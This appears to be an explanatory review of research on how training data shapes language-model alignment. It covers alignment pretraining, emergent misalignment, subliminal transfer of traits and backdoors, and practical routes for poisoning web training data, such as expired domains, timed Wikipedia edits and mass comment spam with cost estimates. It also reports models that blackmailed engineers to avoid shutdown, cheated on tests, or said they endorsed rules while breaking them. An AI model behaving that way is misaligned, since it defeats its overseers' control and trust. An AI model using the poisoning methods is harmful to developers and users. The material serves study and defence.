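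The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. A commercial model wrote the questions from blog posts, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the 2,671 questions from blog posts and podcasts, but none of those in the 1,503 from the textbook, so the researchers could use the textbook questions to test whether an effect extends to new situations. They put every question in eight forms, with the options in both orders.

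| Model | Misaligned choices before post-training, article questions | Before post-training, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | The same, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| AI documents removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned stories added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned stories added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

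Before post-training, the aligned stories had by far the largest effect, which carried over almost fully to the textbook questions. The misaligned stories raised the rate slightly on the scenarios they covered and not at all on the others. Removing documents about AI helped less than adding good examples. Tice and colleagues suspect that the filtered model had learned too little about such situations to recognise what was wrong with the harmful option. In a discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a reader objected to filtering, and the team replied that they did not expect to recommend it because a model trained without documents about AI would reason much worse about the subject.

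The researchers also rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, and added them during midtraining. The novels improved test scores much less than the documents about high-stakes choices did. This may be because most of their text is about plot and other characters. But the novels also resemble the test questions less, so part of the main result may come from the high-stakes documents' similarity to the test.

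### What survived post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations for fine-tuning and about 270,000 preference pairs. The safety data in this set mostly covered refusing harmful requests, not deception or power-seeking by the model itself. With the system prompt for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on aligned stories chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on unfiltered data.

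The model trained on misaligned stories ended with a misalignment rate of 21 per cent, lower than the unfiltered model's. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, which gives post-training a clearer target. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model's misalignment rate had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, when the proportion of misaligned stories in its training data had not changed. The researchers could not explain that drop.

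The same stories did lasting harm when they were added late in training. In further runs, the team added them only during midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens after it. The rate of misaligned choices before post-training rose to 67 and 74 per cent, respectively. After post-training, with the same system prompt, it was still 42 and 43 per cent. These runs used about 500 million tokens of stories, less than a tenth of the amount used when the stories were included throughout training. If the result holds for larger models, a developer has more reason to worry about who writes the midtraining data than about who writes a similar amount of text scattered through pretraining.

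Adding aligned stories throughout training lowered the average score on seven capability tests from 49 to 45 per cent, and adding them late lowered it to 47. With stories throughout, the model's score fell from 85 to 74 per cent on easy science questions and from 66 to 55 on physical common sense, but hardly changed on following instructions. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

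Two-option questions are weak evidence about agents. They show which action a model predicts for an AI when someone lays out both options, but an agent may work for hours without anyone pointing out that it faces a moral choice. The team also tested OLMo 2 7B, an open model that had never seen the synthetic documents, and it chose the misaligned action only 8 per cent of the time with the same system prompt. OLMo 2 is more capable and was trained differently, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it shows that a conventional pipeline can reach the same score. The gap between 9 and 34 per cent may therefore partly reflect how little the team's post-training improved the unfiltered model.

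### Replications in larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a partial replication from March 2026 on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents, another on the same amount of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without safety training.

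On the original two-option questions, the three models came out in the expected order, but much closer together and with far fewer misaligned answers. That order did not hold on other tests. In chat tests, the models trained on either set of documents did at least as well as the model trained on neither, and on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs, the model trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents. Average scores did not differ significantly in agentic tests, which included coding tasks the model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI suggests that either set of documents may simply make alignment more prominent to the model. It tested only one collection of documents, inserted late in training, so other documents or earlier insertion might still work.

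Training on other documents does seem to have improved models' behaviour at Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) follows up an earlier finding that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Training on prompts very similar to the blackmail test reduced the blackmail but did not improve behaviour in a separate, broader assessment. Anthropic reports that training on documents about its constitution (its written principles for the model) and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour on tests that looked nothing like those texts. The company was evaluating its own method on its own models, and outsiders can't repeat the work exactly.

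Researchers also disagree about when to add such text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of pretraining documents. Each comment judged the text so far against a set of written principles. Models trained on these comments from the start later followed the principles better and took fewer risky options in moral dilemmas. Models trained on them only in midtraining did not improve on the dilemmas. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion weights to 19 in one with 3 billion, trained on five times as much data. But adding the comments in midtraining was enough to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make it comply with harmful requests.

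Tice and colleagues found that inserting the text late worked nearly as well as inserting it early. The two groups used different documents, with one set describing other AIs and the other written in the voice the assistant would later use. They also used different post-training, and Minder and colleagues found that the benefit shrank when the post-training conversations did not match the voice from pretraining. No one has yet shown that any one time to add such text is best across methods.

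### Do pretrained tendencies come back?

Later training might suppress a tendency that a model acquired in pretraining without removing it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), by Ji and colleagues, offers a theory of why this could happen, which they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. When further training disturbs the model, its compression of each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size, so the model first loses what it learned from the smaller, more recent alignment dataset. If the pretraining data is a hundred times as large as the alignment data, a disturbance that changes compression of the pretraining data by 0.1 per cent would change compression of the alignment data by about 10 per cent.

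According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the theory predicts that a pretrained model will resist alignment at first, and that a more thoroughly aligned model will rebound faster under later pressure. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, models trained on more aligned data started out better but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on data of the opposite kind. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. The theory rests on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and the researchers lacked the resources to test it across full pretraining and alignment.

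Tice and colleagues tested whether harmless training causes such a rebound. They fine-tuned their finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and the models still made misaligned choices at close to their post-training rates. An earlier version of their paper, *Alignment Pretraining*, had reported that the models drifted back towards their midtraining rates. The later result suggests that ordinary fine-tuning need not undo alignment training. It doesn't refute Ji and colleagues, who used data that opposed the alignment training.

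The documents a model is trained on before fine-tuning can affect the values it learns from fine-tuning. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained a model of about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens describing dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when that costs more. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit meant choosing the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, then given the same fine-tuning, chose profit 92 per cent of the time. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, report the same kind of effect with documents about a developer's written rules for its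 model. Identical fine-tuning led to different values depending on which rules the documents described.

But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change. The researchers also saw a smaller model, which reasoned before choosing, quote the charter and then pick the profitable ship.

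Pretraining and midtraining text seems to matter most where later training leaves the right behaviour open. Even when this text taught a set of rules well, it did not reliably get models to follow the rules that fine-tuning left out. When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, having read about all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model, but only from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter model. An agent meets many situations that its post-training never demonstrated. It may then fall back on habits from earlier text, but these experiments give little basis for predicting which ones.

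### A narrow lesson that spreads

Fine-tuning on a small amount of data can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things other than code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, and fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it.

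A second control kept the flawed code but changed the user's request, which now asked for vulnerable code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The assistant's replies were nearly the same in both datasets, but they implied different things about the assistant. Someone who puts a security hole in an ordinary login page is careless or malicious, but not if a teacher asked for it for a class on security.

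A collection of vulnerable programs written for teaching might be harmless. If a dataset author later removes the explanations and pairs the programs with ordinary coding requests, the result resembles the data that caused the misalignment, even though the code itself is unchanged. A provenance record of who wrote the code would not reveal the problem unless it also recorded what the code was for.

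The leading explanation is that a model learns many characters, or personas, during pretraining. Fine-tuning on covertly flawed code makes a malicious persona more likely, because that persona helps predict the flawed replies, and the model then adopts it when answering other questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this by looking for a shared pattern of internal activity in a model before any fine-tuning. Blocking that pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had not undergone the harmful fine-tuning produced misalignment of up to 45.4 per cent.

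Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked where such personas come from. In four open models, they found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened internal features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features most responsible for the misalignment, and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on synthetic requests and replies built from this content reliably made it misaligned, but fine-tuning on the original human-written documents did not. A model apparently learns what villains are like from stories about them, but learns to act like one from replies written in the assistant's position.

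*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that persona explanations depend on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal activity. It asks whether the spread of misalignment is surprising, given which kinds of text the model already represented as similar before fine-tuning. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats the effect as the erosion of earlier safety training. The persona and erosion explanations overlap, since safety training may have kept a malicious persona unlikely. As a defence, the persona explanation suggests monitoring for particular internal patterns, while the erosion explanation suggests repeating the safety training.

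Pretraining data affects how far misalignment spreads after narrow harmful fine-tuning, at least in a simplified setting. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial dataset to vary the share of misaligned examples in pretraining before this fine-tuning. As that share rose from about a third to all of the data, misalignment in other domains rose from about 7 to 15 per cent on the hardest task but hardly changed on the easiest.

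Pretraining on good text did not reliably protect models from harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and all four became broadly misaligned. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model pretrained on aligned stories was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, and it recommended absolute censorship.

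### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader could find the flawed code or bad medical advice in these datasets, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case where reading the data would not help. They studied distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. The student acquired one of the teacher's traits from data that had no visible connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

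*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves cats. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on about 10,000 of these answers, without the prompt about cats, and ask it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways. In one of the paper's runs with wolves, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and with code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

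Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical account. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it, learning from the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions. A simplified version needs only the gradients used earlier for beliefs. Suppose the trait has shifted the teacher's weights from the shared starting point by a small amount Δ. For any input, let J be the table of rates at which the model's outputs change with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small step η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

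η Jᵀ(JΔ)

where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. The dot product of this step with the teacher's shift shows whether they point the same way:

Δ · η Jᵀ(JΔ) = η |JΔ|²

The student never moves against the teacher's shift, whatever the input is about, because the dot product of the student's step and the teacher's shift Δ is η(J·Δ)², which can't be negative. For example, suppose a model has two weights and one output, with J = (3, 1), Δ = (0.2, −0.1) and η = 0.1. The teacher's and student's outputs differ by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the student moves by 0.1 × 0.5 × (3, 1) = (0.15, 0.05). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the dot product is still positive, at 0.03 − 0.005 = 0.025. If Δ came from training the teacher on cats, imitating the teacher's numbers also lowers the student's loss on cats or leaves it unchanged.

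The argument applies to small steps and doesn't predict how large the effect will be. It also fails when the student and teacher start from different weights. The difference in their outputs then reflects every other difference between the two models, and the same weight may have a different function in each. This fits the early experiments, in which numbers generated by one model family mostly failed to pass a trait to another.

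Tang and colleagues tested how much the models must share, using families of small open models that differ in known ways. They trained many students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without that preference. The table gives their results for models with 160 million weights.

| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
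|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| The order of the data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting point is not necessary, but it makes the transfer far stronger. A few unrelated pairs still showed large effects, with gains of up to 61 points. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary filtered prose, which can hold much more information than lists of numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a study of traits passed down through generations of models, likewise notes that the use of numbers may explain why early attempts between families mostly failed.

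Some traits don't transfer even between identical models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the pattern from the teacher while it generated the numbers, the effect almost vanished. Adding the pattern directly did not change the model's stated preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and subliminal learning failed for those animals too.

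Prompts and training methods also matter. Nief and colleagues' student gave the wolf answers only when its system prompt matched the one used in fine-tuning. With no system prompt, the share of wolf answers fell from 50.4 per cent to 12.9 per cent. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that needs less computing because it trains a small add-on to the weights, and was strongest when the add-on was medium-sized. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA. Tang and colleagues later produced it while training every weight, though in a model tens of times smaller. The dispute matters because pretraining normally changes every weight.

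### The generating model as part of the data's origin

Inspecting the content of model-written data can't establish what another model will learn from it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that researchers have also passed backdoors from teacher to student through such data. The information is mostly in a few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens, and those tokens need not look odd. Scrambling the data may not remove it either. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These random lists still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the teacher's preference in their smallest models, and 5 to 36 per cent in a larger model family.

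A provenance record for synthetic data therefore needs to identify the model that generated it, including the exact version, any fine-tuning and the system prompt. A checksum or signature wouldn't reveal that a supplier's model had a hidden preference when it wrote the data. The risk is probably highest when a developer uses one fine-tuned version of a model to write training data for another version of the same model. Text from an unrelated model, such as the GPT-OSS-120B answers in the K2 Team's fine-tuning set, should carry less risk, though the results with ordinary prose mean it isn't zero.

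A teacher model can influence a student model without writing any of the training text. In one common form of distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies its probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that the teacher's preferences passed to the student this way too, and that a few hundred distinct passages produced about 90 per cent of the effect of 20,000. A provenance record that listed only the author of each document would therefore omit the teacher.

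Testing the teacher first would catch some problems, but a developer has to know what to test for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined 30 colour preferences and found that a student sometimes picked up a related preference more strongly than the teacher's own. Two teachers can also be similarly biased but pass on different amounts of that bias. When Tang and colleagues moved the statements of preference from the end of the teacher's training documents to the beginning, the teacher was about as biased as before, but its students acquired much less of the bias. They conclude that predicting what a teacher will pass on requires examining both its training data and its behaviour.

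## How outsiders' text reaches pretraining data

To change a model through its pretraining data, an attacker must first get something into that data. For years, most research on poisoning assumed that attackers could do this. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and described two attacks that both depend on timing.

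### Lists of addresses and scheduled snapshots

Many image datasets are too large, or too risky under copyright law, to distribute as files. Instead, the publisher releases a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and every developer downloads the images separately. The images can change after the list is published. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the listed address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the developer see different content at the same address.

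At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought domains hosting at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million captioned images, for $60 a year. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because its publisher had taken nearly a year to collect it and some of the domains had lapsed by then. The researchers also bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned, though they returned an error message instead of an image. They then simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, about one in 400,000, in their own copy of LAION-400M. The model they trained on it misclassified the targeted picture 60 per cent of the time.

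Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which keep whatever each page contained when it was copied. The snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach most of them. A false edit made just before an article is copied stays in the snapshot, even though volunteers usually undo vandalism on the live site within minutes.

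If the attacker edits too early, an editor may undo the change before the software arrives, and if the attacker edits too late, the change misses the snapshot. From 18 months of editing records, the researchers estimated that well-timed edits could have got into 6.5 per cent of English articles and about 1 to 25 per cent of articles in other languages, depending on the language. They made no edits, and they expect Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its blocks on abusive users to keep a real attack well below these figures.

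Some maintainers responded to the warning. Six of the image datasets now come with a checksum for each image, and the most popular downloading program has an option to verify them. But three datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no checksums. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release to include trusted editors' corrections. They calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshot schedule.

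Split-view poisoning matters less for text, because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves and every developer who uses a given release gets the same copy. An attacker could still buy an expired domain, but would have to do so before the crawler's next visit.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an outsider could reach the rest of the web by posting comments. The attacker they imagine owns no websites and doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit, but has software that posts automatically, as spammers do. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities that a page accepts comments, that a comment on such a page ends up in the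 extracted text, and that the text then survives filtering.

To estimate the first of these, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 per cent. They replaced the existing comments with poison averaging 37.5 words, working on stored copies of the pages rather than posting to real sites. They then ran the same kind of text extraction and filters that produced Dolma 3.

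| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5 per cent, so the estimate is

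0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent without explaining the difference, but its own factors support the lower figure.)

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent is about twice Wikipedia's share. The comparison shows how much of the web is open to comments, but an attacker would reach 0.13 per cent only by commenting on every page that allows it. The percentages are also not directly comparable, because the 0.13 per cent is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach the final dataset, while Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent is a share of the documents in that dataset.

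A more useful question is how much work a small attack would take. Graf and colleagues take 250 documents as the target, because an earlier study had planted backdoors with that many. An attacker who tried pages at random would need about

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

attempts. Most would fail immediately because the page has no comment section. An attacker whose software skipped those pages would have to post only 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 comments, which is a small job for a spammer.

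Several things could make this kind of attack harder. In a related sample, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 per cent, let people post without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have to search more than 800,000 pages to place the same 250 documents. Many sites also run spam filters or hold comments for approval, which a stored copy of the page doesn't reveal, so Graf and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated how many pages are open. A comment is also only part of its document, so 250 pages with one short comment each may contain much less poisoned text than 250 documents written for the purpose.

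The filters did little to separate poison from ordinary comments. When the researchers left the original comments in place, 7.2 per cent got through, compared with 5.5 per cent of the poison, a difference they do not consider significant. The filters assess the whole page, so a comment is more likely to pass if it appears on a well-written article. One page scored about 300 times the quality threshold despite containing a comment with an absurd claim about gravity. Whole-page assessment may also explain why the survival rate did not rise significantly when the researchers had GPT-4.1 revise its poison comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived.

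Advertising failed as a route, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of sites at once. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it and does not run the scripts that load advertisements. Of more than a million advertising slots, 93 per cent were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. When Graf and colleagues then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but inside frames from other sites, whose text does not become part of the page. The few slots with readable text contained only automatic topic links and stray code.

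Developers increasingly have a language model rewrite web pages before training, which can remove some kinds of poison. After GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia, planted gibberish survived in 1.2 per cent of documents and planted repetition in 1.0 per cent. Harmful answers meant to weaken a model's safety training survived in 70 per cent, but the triggers attached to them survived in only 6.7 per cent. False or slanted claims survived in 65.3 per cent, since a faithful paraphrase keeps their meaning. Rewriting therefore protects much better against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters than against propaganda.

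### What the comments did to models

Graf and colleagues also pretrained five small models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on web text that included such comments. These were short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to pairs of statements that differed only in the company names. When trained on clean data, the largest model gave the statement favouring the promoted company a higher probability in 52.5 per cent of pairs. This rose to 63.7 per cent when the passages made up 0.001 per cent of its training tokens, and to 71.5 per cent when they made up 0.1 per cent.

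Instruction tuning on clean conversations removed much of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model's preference was 18.6 points above normal before tuning and 7.4 points above it afterwards, so about 40 per cent of the effect remained. In the two largest models, less than 15 per cent remained. The pattern was less clear at lower doses, where nearly a fifth of a smaller effect remained in the 1.3-billion-weight model. Poisoned passages formatted as a labelled question and answer left a slight trace in the largest model, while unlabelled ones, which are harder to filter out, left none.

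The estimate of 6,300 comments should not be combined with these results. It relies on the 250-document figure, which comes from backdoor attacks, whereas the trained models learned a general preference from a fixed share of their data. The lowest share tested would be 59 million of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens. At about 50 tokens per comment, that is more than a million surviving comments, out of some 30 million posted. Far fewer might be enough if a preference depends on the number of poisoned passages rather than their share, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two.

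### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages, put out more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. That count comes from the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, and was reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network's sites have poor translations, pages that barely scroll and no search function. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* argues from this that the sites are intended for web crawlers, not people. The American Sunlight Project calls the practice "LLM grooming", which its *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* defines as mass-producing and duplicating false narratives online to manipulate what large language models (LLMs) write.

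Grooming could work during training, when a model learns the claims, or later, when a chatbot finds them through a web search while answering a question. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes search systems that retrieve documents matching the question, add them to the prompt and have the model answer from them. An operator can block a bad site from search in minutes, but blocking it doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it in training.

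*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group DFRLab, looked for evidence that language models had been trained on articles from the Pravda network. The researchers found only 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024, but roughly 40,000 a year later. That is still very few compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release. To test what a model had learned, they gave the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text. This test was of little use for Pravda, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network wrote most of its articles later.

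They did find other propaganda. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, since text repeated many times in the training data is much easier to extract. Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, were missing from the archive for the same reason as the advertisements. Its sites load articles with scripts, so Common Crawl saved empty pages. Its paid press releases did not need scripts, and the model could reproduce some of them, including a company's phone number.

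DFRLab expects the Pravda pages to skew later models' answers on Russian foreign policy. This is possible, but DFRLab's tests measured only memorisation, not belief.

The claim that chatbots had already absorbed Pravda's stories came mainly from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. It reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, and that its count included answers in which the chatbot had identified a claim as disinformation. They repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported a false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim or describing it as unverified.

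All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from narrow questions, and none came from questions about widely debunked claims. NewsGuard had written some of the narrow questions, and the researchers had written the rest to match details found only in Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable coverage. They argue that if training had spread the network's claims through the models, the citations should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

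That is good evidence about search but weaker evidence about training. A chatbot could repeat a claim it had learned in pretraining without citing a source, so counting citations would miss it. A better test would be to turn search off and ask recent models about claims that only Pravda had published.

Later audits found much more Russian material in chatbots' answers, but most of it again came through search. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of answers on disputed subjects. GDI chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, which probably explains most of the difference from the 5 per cent that Alyukov and colleagues found.

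For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around Latvia's parliamentary election. Russian-language answers cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6 per cent of cases, against 4.0 per cent for Latvian-language answers. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of those citations, while openly Russian state media and institutions accounted for most of the rest. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so a lack of reliable coverage can't be the whole explanation, and the language of the question seems to matter at least as much.

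Even people who plan such campaigns may be aiming mainly at search. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* relays Bloomberg's account of documents leaked from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor. One proposal for Germany involved about 200,000 web pages and the "training" of six AI platforms. But a former State Department official quoted in the article describes the method as flooding search engines with pages that refer to one another to reach chatbots indirectly. The evidence so far suggests that Pravda's claims have reached chatbot users mostly through search. Its effect on models trained since 2024 remains largely untested.

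### State media in the training data

The evidence that text reaches training data is much stronger for ordinary state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with CulturaX, an open dataset derived partly from Common Crawl. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the dataset's Chinese-language part. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the matching text.

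Commercial models had apparently trained on some of this text. They correctly completed between 3 and nearly 10 per cent of distinctive 20-word phrases when given the first ten words. To measure the effect, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an older open model. When asked in Chinese about China's government, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese news and general Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but less strongly. As in the experiments with implanted facts, the new text was concentrated at the end of training, so the figure does not measure the effect of 6,400 articles within a full pretraining corpus.

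The pattern also appears in commercial products. Waight and colleagues report on their study's website that nine people compared answers without knowing the original language of each, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of cases. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Good Authority describes a similar result for GPT-5.5. These comparisons are correlational, and the differences could also arise because people writing freely in a language view their country more warmly than outsiders do. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains the combined results.

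This influence need not be deliberate, and the researchers think it probably hasn't been so far. It still shows that states have a practical advantage over someone posting comments. They can publish huge amounts of fluent, consistent text free of charge, other sites copy it, and censorship removes text that would contradict it.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly because they object to AI companies taking their work or to AI development itself. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, alters an artist's images in small ways that are hard for people to see. An image generator that trains on enough of these images learns false associations, such as between the word "dog" and pictures of cats. The tool is meant to make collecting art without permission costly for companies. Its developers demonstrated the effect on models they trained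 themselves, which is weaker evidence than damage to a commercial product would be.

Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, asks website owners to feed faulty material to AI crawlers. Because the site owners cooperate, nobody has to find an open comment form, and the first factor in the HalfLife estimate is close to 1. The material must still survive extraction and filtering. If many sites serve the same text, a developer's deduplication software may discard nearly all the copies. If every text contains different mistakes, the mistakes may cancel out like other random errors. Protesters who only want to make crawling more expensive can still succeed, since developers must then spend more on checking.

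### Has anyone backdoored a commercial model this way?

None of these studies identifies a production model with a confirmed backdoor planted through web data. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of split-view poisoning in two image datasets by searching for domains that had new owners and now served different pictures. The only match was a domain reseller showing advertisements.

Several things may make such an attack hard. Graf and colleagues could test their comments against Dolma 3's filters because those filters are public, but an attacker can't test text against a commercial developer's private filters. Large companies also buy text from publishers they can hold to account. For example, Sadeddine and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp is worth $250 million over five years. Rewriting destroys most unusual triggers, and post-training weakens at least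 some of what remains.

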